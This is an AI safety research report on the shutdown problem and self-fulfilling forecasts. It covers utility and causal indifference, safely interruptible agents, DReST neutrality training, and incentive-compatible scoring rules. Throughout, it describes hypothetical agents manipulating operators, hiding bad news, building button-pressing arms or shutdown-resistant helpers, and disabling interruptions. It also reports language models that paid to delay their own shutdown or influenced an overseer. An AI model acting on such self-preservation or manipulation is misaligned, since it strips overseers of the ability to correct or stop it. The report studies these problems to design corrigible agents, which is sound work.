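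A counterfactual oracle thus avoids self-fulfilling forecasts by giving up on accuracy in the world where people use its answers. This suits questions about future risks, because readers want to know what will happen if they do nothing. It is less suitable for a newspaper's forecast of a bank run if depositors want to know how likely the run is now that everyone has seen the forecast. The oracle doesn't gain from a run, but it also has no reason to avoid a forecast that happens to cause one.

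The method limits which questions people can ask. "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. If the first answer is erased, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which they read the second answer. The automatic scoring system must also be safe from tampering.

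Feedback is scarce too, since the oracle learns only from erased answers. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, 1,000 training examples take about 100,000 questions. The system can ease this shortage by erasing the answers to several questions at once. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning. This version discards no real answers, but the oracle's accuracy then depends on how well the model describes a situation that never occurs.

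*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models the counterfactual oracle using two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other. The paper suggests that this approach should work for incentive problems in many other settings.

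### Setting the button from outside

Causal indifference applies it to the off switch. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit the idea to a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor and state it as a formula. With U_N for ordinary work and U_S for shutdown, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In the first term, we imagine that something outside the model keeps the button unpressed, whatever would otherwise have happened, and leaves everything earlier unchanged. The compensating term instead conditions on "no press", which selects cases that may differ from the rest.

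In the coin example, the agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails, and the original compensating term made this worth 10 instead of 5. The new formula gives a different result:

1. If the agent just watches, the coin lands heads half the time. With the button held unpressed, ordinary work is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
2. If the agent builds the arm, the coin still lands heads half the time. The arm may push after tails, but the button doesn't move, so ordinary work is again worth 5, minus the cost of the arm.
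3. The shutdown term is the same in both cases, because the agent shuts down when something sets the button to pressed.

The real probability of a press does not appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The agent therefore doesn't build the arm if doing so uses any resources, and it has no reason to remove an arm that somebody else has built to press the button on heads.

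Causal indifference also fixes the problem in the construction example, where the compensated agent built machines that ignored the button because doing so gained it 0.01 units of ordinary value. No compensation now cancels the shutdown term, so it counts in full. With the same figures, machines that ignore the button are worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, and machines that obey it are worth 99.99 + 0 = 99.99 (new calculations).

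But the agent can't adapt its preparations to how likely a press really is. In the earlier choice between preparing for shutdown, ignoring it and hedging, a causally indifferent agent always hedges. If a press is 90% likely, hedging earns 2 units less than preparing would (also new). The designer can weight the two terms unequally to suit a likely press, but the weights must not depend on anything the agent can influence.

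### What the operator must still do

Carey and Everitt prove what causal indifference achieves, using a standard that they call shutdown instructability. An agent meets it if three conditions hold:

- It is obedient, which means that it and any helpers it has built always shut down on request.
- It ensures vigilance. A vigilant operator requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse for them than stopping it.
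- It is cautious, so that shutting it down would not leave the operator worse off than a neutral baseline.

The third condition excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable, because even a vigilant operator would have no reason to stop it. They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has, on average, a neutral or positive effect on the operator.

Their Proposition 17 states that causal indifference produces such an agent if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, some obedient policy exists, and the policies that score highest under the formula leave the operator vigilant and the agent cautious. Proposition 16 gives a weaker result for ordinary utility indifference under stronger assumptions. The agent must still be able to obey the request no matter how it acted earlier, so the designer has to assume that it won't build machines that ignore the button. The operator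 must also have some chance of giving each instruction under every policy, and caution must hold automatically. Even then, the proof covers obedience only in situations that arise.

Both propositions assume that indifference leaves the operator vigilant. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the agent earns a small bonus for manipulating the operator, who may then fail to request shutdown even when they want it. Both kinds of indifferent agent take the bonus, and the operator gets an average utility of −1/4, compared with 0 from switching the agent off.

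Neither agent manipulates the operator in order to prevent the shutdown request. Influencing the request is a side effect, and indifference gives the agent no reason to avoid it. The running example is a chatbot rewarded for keeping someone in conversation. It could dull the user's judgment because this prolongs conversations, even if it were completely indifferent to being switched off.

Carey and Everitt suggest making the three conditions hard constraints on what the agent may do. This works by definition, but the designer would have to specify what is actually good for the operator, because vigilance and caution both depend on it. A designer who could do that would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt hope that approximate methods will help, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the operator.

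### Two ways of reweighting

The compensating term of Soares and colleagues closely resembles Chen and colleagues' payment rule for randomised decisions, but it creates an incentive to steer the event, while the payment rule removes one. The compensating term averages ordinary utility over the cases without a press, so it counts only those cases and divides by their total probability. The payment rule similarly counts only the cases that occur and divides by a probability.

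The two setups differ in whether the probability we divide by depends on the outcome (a new derivation). In a randomised decision market, the draw doesn't depend on how well an action would turn out, so the same probability is correct for successes and failures. The arm makes a press depend on the coin, so the probability of no press differs between heads and tails. The table compares dividing by the overall probability of no press with dividing by the separate probabilities for heads and tails.

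| First action | Chance of no press after heads | Chance of no press after tails | Value, dividing by the overall chance | Value, dividing case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 100% | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Build an arm that fails one time in five | 100% | 20% | 8.3 | 5 |
| Build a reliable arm | 100% | 0% | 10 | Undefined |

With the unreliable arm, the overall chance of no press is 60%, and 0.5 × 10 ÷ 0.6 = 8.3. Dividing each case by its own chance of no press gives tails cases without a press five times their usual weight, which makes up for the four in five that the arm removes. The last entry is undefined because a reliable arm leaves no tails cases without a press. No weight can make up for a case that never occurs, so Chen and colleagues require every action to have some chance of being chosen.

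To divide case by case, a designer would have to know how likely a press is in every possible state of the world. A random device removes this requirement. Suppose it locks the button in the unpressed position 1% of the time, and ordinary work counts towards the agent's utility only when the button is locked. Half of the locked cases are tails whether or not the agent has built an arm, so the arm is worth 5 minus its cost. The randomly blocked wire in Armstrong's 2015 design has the same effect.

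Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to their concert robot, which gave everyone a wristband so that it could sell more drinks. Human staff check the ages of a random 1% of customers. If the robot is rewarded for drinks sold to the adults in this group and penalised for drinks sold to the minors, and no other drinks count, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

For an off switch, the designer also needs a device that occasionally presses the button at random, and shutting down counts towards the agent's utility only after those presses. The agent must be unable to tell these presses from the operator's. If it could, it would have no reason to obey the operator, because nothing it did after the operator's press would affect its utility. The operator's press also does nothing while the lock is on, so an operator who randomises must sometimes fail to stop the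 agent, just as a principal who randomises must sometimes take a bad action.

### Planning for a situation that isn't real

Causal indifference needs no such device, because the agent only imagines the button held in each position. But the agent then needs an accurate causal model of what would follow, and the imagined situation can be strange. Taylor's post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes people who press the button, find that it won't go down, and use bombs instead. The agent plans for a world in which the button stays up, so it has a reason to prepare for the bombs, even though the real button works. The designer could tell people not to use bombs if the button sticks, but Taylor calls this "both brittle and unrealistic".

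The same problem can give the agent a reason to manipulate its operators, even though intervening on the button removes its stake in the button itself (a new derivation). Suppose that alarmed operators press the button and, if that fails, cut the power. The formula holds the button unpressed but does not remove their alarm, so the agent still expects that alarmed operators would cut the power and end its work. It can avoid this loss by hiding bad news from them, which also makes them less likely to press the button in reality.

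An oracle that answers as though nobody will read its answer also reasons about an unreal situation, but this affects only the answer, whereas a shutdown agent acts on such reasoning in the real world. Taylor attributes the problem to the agent ignoring most of what is likely to happen, which gives it odd beliefs about how the button relates to what people want. Replacing the imagined event with a rare real one has the same drawback, because the agent still plans only for the rare cases that count. Taylor would prefer a form of indifference that uses neither kind of event, but was unsure whether one exists.

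## Can an agent be made to ignore its own influence on the event?

The methods in the last section have the agent plan for an event determined by something outside the agent. An agent could instead plan for the real event at its real probability, but treat that probability as a fact it cannot change. Research on performative prediction includes an exact version of this idea.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

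Perdomo and colleagues (2020) distinguished two senses in which a prediction can be the best one. Oesterheld and colleagues apply the distinction to scoring rules. Let f(p) be the true probability of the event after a forecast of p, and let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecast of p when the true probability is q.

- A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the highest value of S(p, f(p)). A different forecast would lead to a different true probability, and this comparison takes that into account.
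- A forecast p* is performatively stable if no other report has a higher value of S(p, f(p*)). This comparison keeps the true probability at the level that p* produced.

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. If p* is stable, it is a best report when the true probability is f(p*). The only best report for that probability is f(p*), so p* = f(p*). Conversely, if p* = f(p*), then p* is the best report when the true probability is f(p*), so it is stable.

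In the earlier example with an influence of 0.3, the optimal report is 85%, which makes the true probability 74.5%. That report isn't stable, because a forecaster that took 74.5% as given would do better by reporting 74.5%. The only stable report is the fixed point, 70%. The theorems showing that no scoring rule can guarantee honesty apply only to forecasters that look for the optimal report, not to those that settle on a stable one.

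### Which training methods steer

A developer can reach a stable forecast by retraining the system repeatedly. The system publishes a forecast, the developer records what happens, and the system learns the forecast that best fits those records. If the first forecast in the example is 85%, the next ones are 74.5%, 71.4% and 70.4% (a new calculation). Each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to the fixed point.

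Training by small steps can also reach it, depending on what each step measures. Under the quadratic rule, the slope of the forecaster's expected score has two parts (a new derivation):

slope = 4 × (true probability − report) + influence × stake

The first part of the slope moves the report towards the truth, and the second rewards moving the event. At a report of 70%, the first part is zero, so a forecaster that follows only that part stops there. The second part is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so a forecaster that follows the whole slope starts to exaggerate. It stops at 85%, where the two parts are −0.42 and +0.42 and cancel.

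Ordinary training on stored data uses only the first part, because past outcomes don't change when the model does. Reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, can use both parts. If a system publishes slightly different forecasts and reinforces the ones that score best, the scores include each forecast's effect on the event.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider no-regret learning, where regret measures how much better some alternative would have done. If the alternative is scored on the outcomes that actually occurred, a forecaster's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average prediction error does. They contrast this with a 2022 result by Jagadeesan and colleagues, whose no-regret methods lead to performatively optimal predictions. Large prediction markets also settle near fixed points in Oesterheld and colleagues' model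 if each trader has only a small share of the market.

A developer can reintroduce steering by choosing among trained systems. Krueger and colleagues raised this concern in 2020 about population-based training, in which a developer trains many versions of a system and repeatedly copies the best performers. Suppose each version forecasts for its own town and learns only from stored outcomes. If one version exaggerates by chance and reports 85%, its expected score is 0.598, while an honest version's is 0.580. The developer keeps the version that exaggerates, although no training step rewarded it for influencing the event. A developer who tests two finished systems on live forecasts and releases the higher scorer is selecting in the same way.

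### What stability leaves open

In the bank example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are all fixed points. The table, calculated for this report from Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, shows how repeated retraining affects different starting forecasts.

| First forecast | Second | Third | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 90% |
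| 100% | 94.6% | 92.6% | 90% |

Although 60% meets the definition of stability, retraining never reaches it from any other starting forecast. Near 60%, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from it by about 1.2, so a first forecast of 59% eventually falls to 10% and one of 61% rises to 90%.

The newspaper therefore gets an honest forecast in every case, but the bank's survival depends on where training happened to start. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the system does not pick a fixed point to serve any goal of its own. But nothing guides the system towards the good fixed point either. A principal who knew how depositors react could start training from a low forecast. Otherwise, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, the principal could try to use such a system only where the sole fixed point is desirable.

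Retraining can also fail to settle if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in behaviour. For example, school counsellors may give extra attention to every student whose predicted probability falls below a cut-off. The old debate about predicting social events centred on such reactions. Morgenstern thought accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that accurate forecasts exist, but they did not show how to find them efficiently.

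*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that stay accurate however people react to them. One method forecasts cases one at a time and checks its past errors on similar cases. If its forecasts near 60% were too low and those near 70% were too high, it picks a number in between where the errors balance. After many cases, the forecaster makes each new forecast with a randomly chosen past prediction rule. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, the same rate as when forecasts have no influence.

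Perdomo also proves that if forecasts of yes-or-no events pass certain tests of this kind, the forecasts are performatively stable. The method needs many cases, so it suits predictions about students better than a forecast about one bank.

These forecasts can be honest and still have the largest possible error. In Perdomo's example, any forecast up to 50% makes the true probability one percentage point higher than the forecast, and any forecast above 50% makes it one point lower, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is right on average, but its squared error is 0.25, the highest that any forecast produces. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01, because it makes the outcome nearly certain.

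Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as match them, but Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally want a very capable oracle not to think about influencing the world at all. If the event in Perdomo's example were a bank run, a 100% forecast would almost certainly destroy the bank, yet it would score as well as a 0% forecast, which would almost certainly save it. So steering for accuracy does not ensure a good outcome either.

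### An agent that takes the chance of shutdown as given

The same rule can guide an agent with an off switch. The agent estimates the probability that the switch will be pressed under its current plan, then looks for the plan that would be best if that probability stayed the same. A plan is stable if it is the best one given the probability of a press that it produces. This derivation is new, and it assumes that the agent shuts down when the switch is pressed and that a press is unrelated to anything else the agent cares about.

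Suppose preparing a handover uses 1 unit of utility and saves 5 units if the operator presses the button. At a 90% chance of a press, preparing is worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 units, so the agent prepares. At 10%, preparing would lose it half a unit, so it doesn't. Now suppose the agent could disable the button by giving up 0.1 units. An ordinary maximiser would do this to protect work worth 10 units. The stable agent wouldn't, because it treats the probability of a press as fixed and so sees a loss with no benefit. For the same reason, it won't give up utility to provoke a press.

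The stable agent can combine these two behaviours because it doesn't maximise its true expected utility, which means it passes up gains it knows how to get. A fully indifferent agent can't, since it never needs to adapt its plan to the chance of a button press.

It also has the problem of several stable points. If operators press the button 90% of the time when a handover is ready and 10% of the time when it isn't, preparing and not preparing are both stable, so the agent keeps doing whichever it started with. If those percentages are swapped, neither plan is stable, and the agent can settle only by preparing at random 87.5% of the time. The overall chance of a press is then 20%, at which the agent rates preparing and not preparing equally. Perdomo's forecaster likewise had to randomise when no single forecast was right.

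### Learning as if interruptions will stop

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study a related problem in agents that learn by trial and error. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes.

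The remedy in "Safely Interruptible Agents" is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, a separate set of rules controls the agent's actions until the interruption ends, and then the agent returns to its own policy. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

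One of their proofs uses an agent that can work in two locations. In the first, it can earn 0.9 per step forever, which is worth 1.8 in total because each step counts half as much as the one before. In the second, it can earn 1 per step, worth 2 in total, but the operator interrupts it there at least half the time. Each interruption forces an action that earns nothing, so moving there is worth less than 1.75. An agent that adapts to the interruptions therefore stays in the first location, where nobody interrupts it, while a safely interruptible agent learns to prefer the second.

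Whether an agent learns to ignore its own influence on an event can depend on one detail of the training algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by adding its reward to the value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. When an interruption forces a bad action, Sarsa lowers the estimated value of the situation that led to it, but Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if interruptions leave the agent enough freedom to keep exploring, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

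*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for this problem by letting the agent step on a button that disables interruptions. It classes both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible without modification. Developers often use policy-gradient methods when they train language models with reinforcement learning, so the result for Q-learning does not automatically apply to that training.

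A safely interruptible agent goes further than a stable one. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the goal as a policy that would collect the most reward if there were no more interruptions. Such an agent doesn't plan for a button press, so it wouldn't prepare the handover even if the chance of a press were 90%. The compensated agent of Soares and colleagues has the same drawback.

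### Why most preferences lead to steering

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a similar rule from decision theory. Thornley's 2024 theorem explains why an agent will usually want to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by David Thorstad, sets out the argument. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to press the button itself. Compared with leaving it alone, the second option makes a press less likely and the third makes it more likely. The agent will reliably choose to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

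The theorem does not assume that the agent has numerical utilities or any particular goal. Three of its six assumptions are that the agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available, contain no cycles, and favor a higher chance of a better outcome. The other three are that the agent is indifferent to moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares about tampering with the button only because of the results.

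Thorstad questions how relevant the theorem is to real danger. An operator's request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that updates on it may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about human wishes may also object to tampering after such a request, which would violate the theorem's last assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that designers need this training only if the agent would otherwise ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe, and the theorem does not show that it would.

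### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes training an agent that has no preference between being shut down early and late. With ordinary preferences, even a small change can end an agent's indifference between the two, as the lottery example showed. If an agent is indifferent between a short run with 4 coins and a long run with 10, adding one coin to the long run gives it a reason to delay shutdown.

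Thornley instead proposes Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST agent prefers a run with 11 coins to an equally long run with 10, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths, however many coins each contains. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so the agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

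No single utility scale can describe such an agent, because a short run would have to be worth the same as both a 10-coin and an 11-coin long run. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete, and the proposal avoids the theorem by using them.

Choosing at random between lengths would be dangerous if it meant resisting shutdown half the time. But an agent can rarely guarantee how long it will run, and its actions usually only make some lengths more likely than others. For these cases, Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality, under which the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between lengths. Under a stronger version, Neutrality+, the agent maximises its expected utility while treating the probability of each length as fixed. This is close to the stable agent's rule. The table gives an example.

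| Action | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7.0 |
| Pay one coin to delay it | 3 | 9 | 90% | 8.4 |

An agent that maximises expected coins pays to delay shutdown. A neutral agent compares only runs of the same length. Paying would leave it one coin worse off in both short and long runs, so it does not pay for the delay.

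This comparison can bring back the problem of managing the news (this derivation is new). In the coin example, suppose that a run is short if the arm presses the off switch, and that a short run is worth nothing. If the agent just watches, long runs are worth 5 on average. If it builds the arm, every long run follows heads and is worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so makes long runs better and short runs no worse.

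The agent ignores how often shutdown happens but still cares which cases end in shutdown. The derivation of the stable agent avoided this problem by assuming that a button press was unrelated to anything else the agent cares about. Causal indifference avoids it by holding the button's state fixed.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and several co-authors designed a reward to produce this behaviour, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row without being able to tell which lengths it has already chosen. Each time, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

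λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current attempt, n is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length.

Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run. The other factor lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen more than its share of the time. If λ is 0.8 and an agent has chosen the long run seven times and the short run three times, a perfect long run now earns 0.8² = 0.64 and a perfect short run 0.8⁻² ≈ 1.56 (this report's calculation). Because the agent can't see this history, it can't deliberately alternate. It does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting as much as it can.

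Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the reward on simple agents in small grid worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks. In each grid, the agent collected coins before an automatic shutdown, which it could delay by stepping on a button. The table shows average results in grids the agents had not seen in training. PPO and A2C are common reinforcement-learning methods.

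| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Neutrality measures how randomly the agent chooses the length of its run, and choosing two lengths equally often scores 1. A score of 0.75 means choosing one of them about 79% of the time. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. The DReST agents scored higher on usefulness than the ordinary ones, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suspect that random choices kept the agents from memorising their training grids.

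A newer version of *Towards shutdownable agents* describes training two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option at each of two run lengths. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5%, and Llama gave them 78.9%. After training, on new kinds of task, Qwen gave them 48.7% and Llama 50.2%, and both models almost always avoided the bad options.

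The more important test used 500 prompts of a kind the models had not seen in training. The model could make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length, as in the earlier example with coins.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before | After | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 29.7% | 59.4% | 0.6% |
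| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% | 22.7% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training never rewarded the models for refusing to accept a loss to influence shutdown, so this is evidence that neutrality can carry over from simple choices to uncertain ones. But a neutral agent would never accept such a loss. At a rate of 29.7% per choice, Qwen would do so at least once in five independent choices with a probability of 83% (calculated for this report). A developer could almost eliminate this by making the model always give its most likely answer. But the model would then also stop choosing at random between lengths, and POST defines having no preference as choosing at random.

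In an earlier experiment by the same group, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B could gain a longer run by influencing a human overseer. DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

The newer version also includes control tests in which influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, so a neutral model should have been willing to do it. The trained Qwen was willing, but the trained Llama had become reluctant. Llama seems to have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown at all, which is safer in some cases but isn't the rule the theory describes. All of these tests ask a model to pick from a written list, so they don't show how an agent would behave if it had to discover for itself a way to resist shutdown.

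### Objections to neutral agents

Hudson objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were certain. Suppose a command works 999 times in 1,000. The agent judges an action partly by what it would achieve if the agent ran for a long time. After a shutdown command, that happens only if the command fails, so the agent assumes failure in that part of its judgment.

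How much this matters depends on what the agent can still gain in the short run (a new derivation). If the agent follows Neutrality+ and takes the real probabilities as fixed, the long run has a weight of 0.001, so a benefit of 1 unit in the short run outweighs anything less than 999 units in the long one. But if the agent's goals give it nothing more to gain in the short run, it will act on the one case in 1,000. It may spend its last moments preparing to carry on working instead of leaving things in good order for the operator. Designers can reduce the problem by giving the agent a reason to shut down well.

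Neutrality also does not stop an agent from building helpers that resist shutdown. In a comment on the newer paper, a co-author concedes that a POST agent would build helpers if they looked useful enough at every length, but gives two reasons to think the risk is manageable. First, the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. Second, an agent that won't sacrifice anything to avoid an early shutdown also won't sacrifice anything to hide what it is doing, so people would probably notice. The second reason is weaker if concealment requires no sacrifice or also helps the agent with its task.

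Thorstad objects to the design mainly because it reduces performance too much. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent chooses at random between doing that and taking only the coin it can reach in two steps. If the long run offered 100 coins and the short run one, the neutral agent would collect 50.5 on average (an illustrative calculation) and still get a perfect usefulness score.

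Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for not paying tax or they won't, and that either way they are better off keeping the money. But not paying makes jail more likely, which this person ignores. A neutral agent similarly ignores that its actions can give it more time to do good work.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the usual idea of usefulness. If they scored agents on total coins, the best agents would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, because they act like agents that are sure they can't change when they will be shut down. The group has not yet tested this but plans to.

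In Thorstad's example, the agent loses coins because, as its designer wanted, it doesn't reliably delay its own shutdown. The objection is stronger when the operator would like the agent to run longer. In another new example, suppose a delivery robot has to stop work for ten minutes to recharge, and a flat battery counts as shutdown. Recharging makes a long run more likely but reduces the work done in a run of any given length, so a neutral robot won't recharge. The designer could reward recharging directly, but would have to think of every such case in advance.

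## Should the agent be given a stake in the right outcome instead?

A neutral robot neglects its battery because its designer has removed its interest in how long it runs. The designer could instead give the agent a stake in the event, chosen so that the agent gains whenever the principal does. The agent would still have a reason to influence the event, but in the direction the principal wants.

### Paying more when success is likelier

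Othman and Sandholm proposed such a rule for an expert who advises on a choice between actions. Symmetric scoring rules fail here because the expert may promote a bad action whose result is easy to predict. Under the asymmetric rule, an expert who reports a chance p of success for the chosen action receives 1 − (1 − p)² if it succeeds and −p² if it fails. If the true chance is q, the expected pay is

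q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)²

The expert does best by reporting p = q, which earns q². Because q² rises with the chance of success, the expert wants the principal to take the action most likely to succeed. In the earlier example, action A had a 50% chance of success and B had 25%. The expert now earns 0.25 by reporting honestly, which leads the principal to choose A, but only 0.0625 by telling the lie that made the principal choose B (a new calculation).

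The asymmetric rule doesn't stop the expert from exaggerating when people react to the forecast itself. In the earlier example, where each extra point in the forecast raised the true probability by 0.3 points, the quadratic rule led the expert to report 85% instead of an honest 70%. The asymmetric rule leads the expert to report 100%, which makes the true probability 79%, compared with 74.5% under the quadratic rule. This result is also new. If the event is a project's success, the principal gets a less accurate forecast but a higher chance of success. If the event is a bank run, the principal must score the bank's survival as the success, because otherwise the rule rewards the expert for causing runs.

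### Shares in the project

Chen and colleagues consider asking a single expert to recommend an action. The simplest payment is a percentage of the profit. The expert then wants the most profitable action, and the principal can always follow the recommendation, without the random choices needed to get honest forecasts for every action.

They prove that a suitable payment rule exists only if a convex function with a tangent at every point can represent the principal's preferences over probabilities of outcomes. This is because the expert's best expected pay is always convex, as with scoring rules, and the principal's ranking has to match it. Anyone who maximises expected value meets this condition. A parent with one treat and two children may not, if the parent would rather toss a coin than pick a child, because no convex function can rate the coin toss above both of its possible results.

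*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) covers cases where the principal later learns something relevant, such as the level of demand, whatever the decision. It proposes paying the adviser the value the recommended action has for the principal in that state of the world. The argument holds only if the advice does not affect what the principal observes.

A principal might also want a forecast of what the recommended action will lead to. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that the principal can reward little of this forecast without giving the expert a reason to recommend a worse action. Suppose the best action is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad one. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad action, so the expert recommends the bad action.

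They prove that, apart from the recommendation itself, payments can strictly reward honesty only about the action's expected utility to the principal. Paying for accuracy about anything else, such as the chance of a particular outcome, would recreate the same problem. With only two outcomes, expected utility determines the probability of each, so the asymmetric rule can obtain a complete forecast for the chosen action.

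The payment must also rise linearly with the utility the principal actually obtains. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret this as selling the expert shares in the project. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the next one would cost more than it is worth, and the principal can infer the project's expected utility from the number bought.

The asymmetric rule is a scheme of this kind (a new derivation). Suppose a share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and its price climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as the expert buys up to two shares. An expert who believes the chance of success is 50% buys one share for a total of 0.25, gaining 0.75 if the project succeeds and losing 0.25 if it fails. The asymmetric rule gives the same gain and loss when the expert reports 50%.

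Oesterheld and Conitzer's requirement that every action have the same price schedule helps explain why decision markets go wrong. In Othman and Sandholm's market, shares in action A opened at 0.80 and shares in action B at 0.20. The trader promoted B, the worse action, because its shares were underpriced and A's were not.

If there are several experts, the principal must also forbid short-selling, because it would let an expert profit if the project did badly. The expert in the solar and wind example in effect sold solar short and then steered the company towards it.

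### Experts who can sabotage the project

An expert may also be able to change the outcome directly. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen could encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release could encourage sabotage. They call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it gives nobody a reason to take harmful actions, and they describe every proper scoring rule that meets this standard.

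The expert's stake in the outcome shows what the standard requires (this derivation is new). Under the quadratic rule, an employee who reports a 20% chance of an on-time release has a stake of −1.2 in that release, and would gain 0.12 on average by making it ten percentage points less likely. Under the asymmetric rule, the stake after a report of p is 2p, which is +0.4 here and never negative, so the employee has no reason to cause a delay.

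This protection is expensive with many experts. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned scheme for n experts can cost the principal roughly n times as much as one that ignores sabotage. A market usually limits its total cost by paying each trader only for improving on the previous forecast. But under the asymmetric rule, a trader who lowers the forecast from 80% to 50% has a stake of 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so they gain from failure. Paying each expert separately avoids negative stakes, but the principal must then pay in full for every forecast.

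*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models an ordinary market whose traders control the result. Alice and Bob trade in turn and then vote, and the market pays out according to their average vote. If Alice has raised the price above 50%, she votes yes whatever she privately believes.

Alice may also set the price to win Bob's cooperation. Under the quadratic rule, if she stops at 75%, Bob does best by pushing the price to 100% and voting yes as well. If she goes higher, she leaves him too little profit, and he does better by betting and voting against her. In one calculated case, Alice settles on 75% even if there is only a 5% chance that Bob will trade. The price then reflects how the two can share the profit, and little of what Alice knows.

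### An agent that is unsure what people want

An AI agent can have a stake in a person's utility without anyone writing that utility down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Both receive U, the human's utility from the action, if the action goes ahead, and zero if the robot is switched off.

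A rational human who knows U allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which can't be lower than the value of acting or of switching off. It is higher than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot has a positive reason to leave its off switch working.

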